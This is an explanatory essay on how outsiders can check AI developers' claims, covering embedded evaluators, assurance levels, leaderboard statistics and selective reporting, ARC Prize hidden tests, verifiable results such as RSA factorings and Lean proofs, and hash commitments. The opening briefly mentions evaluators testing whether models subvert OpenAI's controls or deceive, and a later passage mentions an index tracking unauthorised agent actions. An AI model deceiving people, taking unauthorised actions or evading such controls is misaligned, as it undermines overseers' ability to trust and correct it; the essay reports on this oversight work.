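Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls, and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like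 contract work, which seems right. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it isn't designed to convince outsiders of anything.

Three of the arrangements compare as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
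| What the company can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can disclose about its limits | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affected the conclusions, and what it couldn't assess | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

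Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

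Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it. This restriction is serious because outsiders can't test that model themselves, as they can with released models. The unredacted findings will still go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than OpenAI's managers will read them.

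OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay may be reasonable if a report describes a flaw that attackers could use. It does more harm when the report tests a capability claim, because companies now replace their models every few months and a late report may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several safety researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

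### Levels of assurance

The terms of outside evaluations vary so much that "independently evaluated" could mean almost anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a common scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit took on trust.

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The proposal recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
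- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information and has them assess the company as a whole, with less reliance on its statements. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

METR's work at Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-2. A hostile government would want AAL-4 because it fears being deceived. It would also have to trust the auditor, and it might not trust an American nonprofit. Sealed hardware could eventually help by letting auditors test weights without being able to copy them.

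Brundage and colleagues also address the incentives that Lizzeri described. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They recommend looking urgently for ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company under audit. A separate body would audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees company accountants in the United States. Audit findings would lapse when the system changed enough to undermine them. (METR, Apollo and Transluce all have staff among the authors, and would presumably get some of the work.)

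The proposal covers audits of safety and security, where it's often unclear what an auditor should measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies rarely make standardised, verifiable claims about risk and researchers haven't settled how to measure it. Cotra would rather make the evidence public than rely on experts' private judgment. Many capability claims are easier to audit. An evaluator with the right access could check today whether a named model scored 25.2% on 180 problems with a given scaffold and computing budget.

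## Using public leaderboards as evidence

The organiser of a public leaderboard tests many companies' models with the same procedure and publishes the ranking, whereas an embedded evaluator studies one company's models in depth. A developer whose model ranks first can cite somebody else's test, which people accept far more readily than the developer's own claim that the model is very good. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment now depended partly on one such leaderboard.

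### Rankings that count votes

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, started at UC Berkeley in April 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site names the models only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024 and finds that the crowd agreed well with expert raters.

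A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, which gives each model a score R such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

Software finds the scores that best fit all the votes. Only the gap between two scores matters. The constants 10 and 400, which the blogger realcwl lists, just put the scores on the same scale as chess ratings. A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of the time, a 100-point lead 64%, and a 400-point lead 91%.

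A gap between leaderboard scores can look large even when the difference in win rate is small. In September 2026, Arena rated Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, at 1475. With that 31-point gap, Fable 5 would be expected to beat GLM-5.3-Flash 54% of the time, although it cost $40 per million tokens and GLM-5.3-Flash cost 21 cents.

The scores also contain chance error. After n votes in battles against equally strong opponents, a model's score has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 347/√n points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum before Arena lists a model, and 3.5 points after 10,000.

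Chiang and colleagues allowed for this error in the ranks. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole range of plausible scores lies above its own range, so several models can share first place. This makes it unlikely that any model ranks too low, but a model can still rank too high. A new model with a wide range may share first place only because it doesn't yet have enough votes to rule that out.

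Votes measure what people like, which may differ from what is correct, especially when the voter can't check the answer. Arena tries to correct for some irrelevant influences on votes. In May 2026 it found two such influences in a new source of votes: voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

### Rankings that average many tests

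Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs the tests for its Intelligence Index itself, with the same prompts and general settings for every model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1 of the index, the version current in November 2026:

| Category, each 25% of the index | Tests, with their weight and number of tasks |
|---|---|
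| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (15%, 91), AutomationBench-AA (5%, 657), GDP.pdf (5%, 100) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%, 132), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%, 66) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%, 70), CritPt v2 (10%, 40) |
| General | AA-Omniscience (15%, 3,000), HLE-Diamond (10%, 1,000) |

Raschka, who keeps a gallery of language models, reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. With equal weights, these scores average 26.0. The average would be 29.0 if knowledge work counted for 40% of the index and the other categories for 20% each. For a customer who only wants a coding model, the coding score is more useful than either average.

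A test's weight in the index depends little on how many tasks it has. One CritPt problem is worth 0.25 index points, 50 times as much as one AA-Omniscience question, so a few lucky answers on the small tests can move the total. For a model that solves about half the tasks in every test, the standard error of the index is roughly 1.7 points if the tasks are a random sample of those the company might have chosen. Some of this error cancels out when two models attempt the same tasks, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that the leading model is better.

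Other AI models do part of the marking. The judges on AA-Briefcase are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which also have models in the ranking. Artificial Analysis divides the work among three judges to limit favouritism. Developers could also train on the questions in GDP.pdf and HLE-Diamond, which are not private, unlike the AutomationBench tasks.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index also changes between versions. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported that version 4.0 replaced three tests that had become too easy, and that GPT-5.2 led it with a score of 51. The same score on version 5.0.1 would mean something different, so anyone quoting the index should give the version number.

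### ARC Prize's secret questions

The ARC Prize Foundation divides its puzzles into three sets. Anyone can practise on the public set. The foundation uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which means sending the questions to the developer's computers. It reserves the private set, which very few trusted parties can access, for its open competition. For ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, it put 120 tasks in each hidden set and matched their difficulty so closely that scores on the two should differ by less than one percentage point.

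Results from 2024 illustrate the value of hidden questions. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compares scores on the public and semi-private sets of ARC-AGI's first version. A program that had won an earlier competition scored 39% on the public set and 17% on the semi-private set, while a newer entry by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% and 43%. The public tasks were somewhat easier, which may explain part of the first program's drop, but a reader who saw only the public scores would have thought the two programs about equally good.

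A score counts as "ARC Prize Verified" only if the foundation has run the test on hidden questions. Its ARC Prize testing policy sets these conditions:

- For commercial models, the provider must agree to keep no copy of the questions, and the company must normally earn more than $10 million a month.
- ARC Prize reports a single run, which may cost at most $10,000, and doesn't average several runs.
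- It publishes the result within 30 days of the model's release, or of the test if the model is already public. Sponsors, who include AI companies, can't delay it.
- Outside developers can submit systems if they release the full code. ARC Prize accepts the score if the public and semi-private results agree to within 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

Outsiders cannot easily check the promise to keep no copy, so the foundation calls the set "semi-private". It looks for leaks by comparing scores on the two sets, since a model that had seen the hidden questions should do suspiciously well on them. It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

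The spending limit rules out some impressive results. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the first version at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Today's limit would pay for 50 tasks at the lower price and not even one at the higher. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting, so customers again got a weaker performance than the one in the announcement. (ARC Prize's own September 2026 run of GPT-6 Astra cost $26,000, so it must have made an exception, counted costs differently or set the limit later.)

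### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In the launch text, which Willison reproduces, Meta advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it was different from the one people could download. LMArena had ranked it under the name Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

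LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Meta's Maverick model. The Decoder (2025) described that version's answers as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it placed 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

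heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "experimental". LMArena blamed Meta all the same, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, because Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". The 1417 was presumably an honest score for the experimental model. It just wasn't evidence about the model Meta was giving away.

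### Publishing the best of 27

Meta had also tested many versions privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Adding Arena's separate leaderboard for image questions brought Meta's total to 43. A developer could see the private results, release the variant it preferred, and leave the other scores unpublished.

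This raises the published score even if the variants are equally good. Each score includes some luck, and the developer picks the luckiest. If every score has a standard error of s, statistical theory gives the expected excess of the highest one:

| Equally good variants | Expected excess | Excess if s = 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 s | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 s | 15 |
| 27 | 2.0 s | 20 |
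| 50 | 2.25 s | 22 |

Twenty extra points raise a model's apparent win rate against an equal opponent only from 50% to 53%, but they can move it up several places where scores are close together. Singh and colleagues showed this by secretly submitting the same small model twice. It scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine in between.

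LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the ranges for the two identical models overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That's true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score is exploiting that noise.

LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing and reported about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that these numbers came from an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The formulas above give 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's estimate looks about right for luck alone.

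Real variants aren't equally good, however. Suppose their true abilities also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each score has a standard error of 10. The highest-scoring of 27 variants would then beat the average by about 28 points, half from luck and half from real ability. LMArena argues that the real half of that lead is a benefit, because testing helps developers find their best model. Customers get that half if the developer releases the winner, though that model may be better only at pleasing Arena's voters.

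Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure the gain on Arena itself. But ArenaHard's questions come from Arena, so some of the gain would probably carry over.

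The two sides were closer on other facts than the exchange suggested. LMArena accused the researchers of reporting that open models received only 8.8% of the data, when the true figure was 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together. As for secrecy, LMArena said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the old rules hadn't made this clear. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.)

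### What Arena changed

The paper made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy dated 30 April 2026, adopts only some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | No. Arena shares them privately with the developer |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed number. The limit is Arena's capacity |
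| Remove open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose match-ups to reduce uncertainty fastest | No. New and leading models may appear more often, but Arena reweights the votes to compensate |
| List every model removed | Yes |

Arena's main remedy for lucky scores is a "preliminary" label, introduced in September 2025. A model that Arena tested anonymously before release carries the label until it receives enough new votes. New votes are a good remedy because they are cast after the developer has chosen which variant to release, so luck in those votes can't have affected the choice. If the old votes stay in the total, some of the bias remains. For example, combining 1,000 old votes with a 20-point excess and 2,000 new votes with none would leave an excess of about 7 points.

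Arena has also narrowed the Llama 4 loophole. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, nobody can stop the test or keep the score off the leaderboard.

By late 2026 Arena had expanded well beyond chat. In June it launched a ranking of AI agents that uses signals such as how often users had to correct a model. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions. These methods are still changing. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on 12 October a new way of counting command-line errors moved many models in one of the agent rankings, although the models themselves hadn't changed.

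### When a rank is informative

A gap between two models' scores is good evidence that one is better only if it exceeds its margin of error. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the gap has a standard error of about 14, so equally good models will differ by 28 points or more about one time in twenty. A smaller lead may still be real, but it's weak evidence, especially if the developer chose the model from many private variants. The uncertainty ranges of neighbouring models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index often overlap widely.

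More questions reduce the error only if they are independent. A hundred questions made from four slight variations on each of 25 puzzles provide little more information than the 25 puzzles would. Secret questions matter most when a developer has a strong reason to train for the test. Equal conditions matter whenever the set-up can change the score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize does best on secrecy, and Arena does best on the number and freshness of its questions. Artificial Analysis covers the widest range of work, which makes it a good but imprecise first guide for customers.

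A developer's claim to be "number one" also needs a date, because ranks go out of date. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led its index for about a year from March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months.

Even a well-run ranking shows only which model did better on the test, and the leader may still fail most of the tasks. Public rankings are also of little use for assessing a system a developer plans to keep private. Arena, for example, lists only models that are publicly available or soon will be.

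## Showing results that anyone can check

A developer that keeps a system private can still publish what the system produced. This works well for results that are hard to find but easy to check, like a finished sudoku. A sceptic can check every row, column and box in a minute or two without needing to know who or what filled them in.

### Two record factorings

Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but finding the two primes from their product is very hard. RSA encryption, which protects much of the internet's traffic, depends on this difference. In 1991 the company behind it began publishing challenge numbers, each the product of two secret primes.

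On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". Anyone could confirm this with a single division, as Hall points out in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, factored the larger RSA-896 with Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors, each 135 digits long. They end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. An invented pair could also pass this test, but only the true factors multiply to give all 270 digits.

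*RSA-250 Factored* (2020) describes the previous record, and Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, gives the computing time for the latest one:

| | RSA-250 (2020) | RSA-260 (2026) | RSA-896 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in decimal digits | 250 | 260 | 270 |
| Computing time | 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors | 4,900 days on one GPU (a chip of the kind that runs AI models) | About 30 years on one GPU |
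| Reported role of AI | None | Cognition's Devin agents helped to write and tune the code | Claude adapted existing software to run on GPUs |

The 130-digit factors prove that somebody found them, but they don't show how, and they are consistent with all of the following accounts. The day after Lu's post, Hall reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI, though there were conflicting reports from Devin. Lu claimed, perhaps as a joke, to have used pencil and paper. A week later Lu published a technical account, which kjfriedo summarises in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu's account describes a well-known algorithm, help from Devin and a cost of about $414,000.

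Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Hall that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computing as RSA-250. A skilled team with enough money could therefore probably have factored RSA-260 without AI. The two records are good evidence of what AI agents can do only if one believes Lu and Weis about who did the work.

They also don't show that anyone can break the RSA keys now in use. *New RSA number factored* puts the strength of a key the size of RSA-260 at 74 bits, so breaking it takes about 2^74 steps. The usual estimate for RSA-2048, a common standard, is 112 bits, which means 2^38, or about 275 billion, times as much work.

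### What a proof checker checks

A mathematical proof is also easier to check than to find, but checking a long one can still take experts months. Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer check them. The user writes both the theorem and its proof as code. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of logic. Proofs can also use Mathlib, a shared library that contained nearly 300,000 theorems by October 2026 (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

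The kernel can't tell whether the theorem means what its author claims. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

A Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers all natural numbers is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An AI could disprove this version in a line or two, and someone could then carelessly announce in a press release that it had found a counterexample to the theorem itself.

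A Lean file may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, a bit under half of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 results, out of 290 with code, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "proved in Lean" would be wrong for about one in eight of the 290. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

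Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any AI-written Lean proof:

- Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that exact statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean? (This can happen in principle. Lean's developers published a post-mortem on a kernel bug in August 2026.)

Computers can answer the last three questions, but the first needs a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean, and answering it can take a lot of work. When the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, the theorem's statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

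### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. If it is true, all the function's zeros lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper.

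The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. They could do this so quickly because other people had already answered Buzzard's first question. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported on a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib. Because experts had vetted that statement, people could know what the 17 million lines proved without understanding them.

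Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof file. The community then wrote a short file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof, so a false proof would have had to exploit a flaw in each one. The checkers worked from an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

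Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof for hidden assumptions. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but the scripts are public, so a rival who distrusts Claude can run them without it. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic posted a version with only 76,000 lines, which also passed.

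Proofs on paper take much longer to check. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), one mathematician had been reading it for months. Readers using AI models reported problems with the draft within about eight hours.

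Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) objects that believing a Lean-verified result is still "basically an appeal to authority". That's true of most readers, who will never compile a proof and simply trust the Lean community. A rival laboratory can compile the proof itself, though it needs a large computer to do so. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Any serious rival owns a comparable machine.

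### The attack on HAWK

Some results need expert judgment but can still convince people quickly. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. A key that should take 2^128 steps to break would then take 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

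Even 2^64 steps is a very large computation, so cryptographers normally judge such an attack by following its reasoning. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, as Ivezic (2026) recounts in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Their withdrawal is better evidence for the attack than a certifier's praise, because they knew the scheme best and had a strong reason to look for a mistake in it.

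### How much people helped

A correct result doesn't show how much of the work the AI did. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine*, which compared Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Lean certifies a proof in the same way whether a number theorist produced it with Claude's help or a model produced it from a single prompt, but the two cases support quite different claims about AI capability.

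The length of a proof is a rough clue to whether a person or a machine wrote it. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. At that rate, 17 million lines would take 680 work-years, so Alpöge can't have typed them. But a proof can be padded, and the 76,000-line version would take only about three work-years. The line count shows that a machine wrote the code, but not who had the ideas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of choosing the approach and then falling behind: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

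An open dispute in biology concerns human guidance. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

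Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought a likelier explanation was that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic had told *The New York Times* that it didn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them. If true, this answers the suspicion of copying but not Mestre's point about guidance. Other biologists can study the enzyme system, whose function was still unknown in early October, but that won't reveal who told the agents where to look. To find out, somebody outside Anthropic would need the full record of instructions to the agents, including any earlier searches that shaped those instructions.

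### Ten problems that weren't open

Part of a claim can be correct and easy to check while the impressive part is false. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Weil soon deleted the post.

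The solutions were real, and finding them in obscure papers was useful, but the claim that nobody had solved the problems before was false. A single old paper is enough to disprove such a claim. Confirming it is much harder, because an earlier solution may be in a journal that nobody has thought to search. This risk is small for the RSA numbers and the Riemann hypothesis, because so many people would have noticed an earlier solution.

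Critics can quickly refute a false claim if it is specific, because they know exactly what to look for, while a vague claim, such as that a model "reasons like a mathematician", could survive for years. Three of OpenAI's October 2026 papers, all without Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

### Failed attempts, cost and other tasks

Published successes also don't show how often the system fails. Ten correct proofs look the same whether a model attempted ten problems or a thousand. Each proof is still correct however many attempts failed, whereas the highest of 27 leaderboard scores tends to overstate a model's ability. Readers would be mistaken only if they inferred a success rate from the ten proofs.

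A result is more convincing when the problem was chosen in advance. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that earlier successes might have been on famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. The Riemann hypothesis was harder to dismiss this way, because people had for decades named solving it as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The developer may still have failed at other famous problems without saying so.

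Hidden failures also make results look faster and cheaper to produce. OpenAI said that its models worked for three hours on average on each October result. If they had spent as long on nine problems they failed to solve for every one they solved, each success would have taken 30 hours. Anthropic reported that the attack on HAWK took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, but the attack would be just as valid if it had cost $10 million. Readers therefore have to take the developer's word for such figures, as they do for training costs.

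People disagree more about how far the ability extends. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. That seems plausible for programming and mathematics, where a model can try something, see whether it worked and try again. The proof is much weaker evidence of ability at tasks without a quick and reliable check, such as advising a patient or negotiating a treaty.

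### Why rivals believe these results

A hostile government may not trust any certifier that the developer would accept. But it can check a factorization or a Lean proof with its own staff and computers, and even with a proof checker it wrote itself. It doesn't need an account with the developer, so the developer can't prevent the check by refusing to serve it.

The developer can keep the model secret, because checking a proof in Lean requires the proof and the statement but not Claude's weights, scaffold or prompts. A laboratory with a weak model also can't produce the same evidence by other means. It could perhaps have hired experts and rented enough GPUs to factor RSA-260, but it couldn't have bought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one.

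The rival learns only what the laboratory can do with its model, staff and money combined, but that is enough for many decisions. A government worried about its encryption, for example, has to plan for an attack on it whether Claude or a cryptographer devised the attack.

This kind of evidence works only when the developer can safely publish the result. Anthropic could describe the attack on HAWK because nobody had deployed the scheme. Publishing an attack on software or encryption in daily use would endanger everyone who relies on it. For this reason, developers hold back some vulnerabilities under hash commitments, and Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026.

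## Proving a secret discovery without revealing it

A developer that holds back a dangerous discovery, such as a serious flaw in a web browser, can still give rivals a way to check its claim. A hash commitment lets outsiders check the finding later, once it is safe to publish. A zero-knowledge proof lets them check a particular fact about it now, even if the developer never publishes the rest.

### How a hash commitment works

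A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one comma gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file. A developer can use a hash function like this:

1. Write down the finding in full.
2. Add a long random string to the document.
3. Compute the hash of the whole file and publish only the hash.
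4. Publish the file, including the random string, once the danger has passed.
5. Let anyone hash the file and compare the result with the published code.

The random string protects findings that are short or predictable. Suppose a finding names only one of 10,000 functions in a program and one of 20 common types of flaw. An attacker could hash all 200,000 combinations in about a second and see which one matched the published hash. With a 256-bit random string in the file, the attacker would also have to guess the string, which has 2^256 possible values. A long report is hard to guess even without a random string.

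If the hashes match, the developer had the file when it published the original hash, because it couldn't have found a different file with the same one. The hash doesn't show that the file is true or important. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used this method for Anthropic and noted that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". Even after the developer publishes the file, readers can't tell from the hash whether a model or a human expert found the flaw.

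A developer could also cheat by publishing hashes of a hundred guesses and later revealing only the correct one. Outsiders should therefore count the hashes a developer has published and ask about any whose contents it never revealed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and reports that over 40 other organisations received access to the model so that they could secure their own software.

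More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet. Carlini and colleagues therefore described a few patched ones in detail, such as a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and published 15 hashes for discoveries they couldn't yet describe. They promised to replace each hash with the document it was made from within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August.

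One hash covers a flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers apart on shared cloud computers. A flaw that Anthropic has since listed in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor, seems to fit the description, but only the original file could prove that it is the same one.

Fifteen hashes couldn't support a claim about thousands of flaws, even if every file proved genuine. In May, Anthropic added a public ledger with a hash for each finding it had reported or planned to report. According to Anthropic (2026), each entry starts as only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity ratings after it reports the flaw, and the software's name when the disclosure window closes. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, which makes it harder to hide failed guesses.

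The dates are less reliable. Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. To check what Anthropic had in June, a sceptic needs a copy of the ledger saved that month by someone other than Anthropic.

### From candidates to patches

Anthropic publishes running totals alongside the ledger. The Next Web and Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, reported some of the May figures:

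| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is only a possible flaw that a model has flagged. Reviewers, mostly from six security firms working with Anthropic, confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they had checked by November, but they had checked only 17% of the total. Anthropic sends them the most serious candidates first, so the 94.2% may not apply to the rest. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to the people who maintain the software without this independent check.

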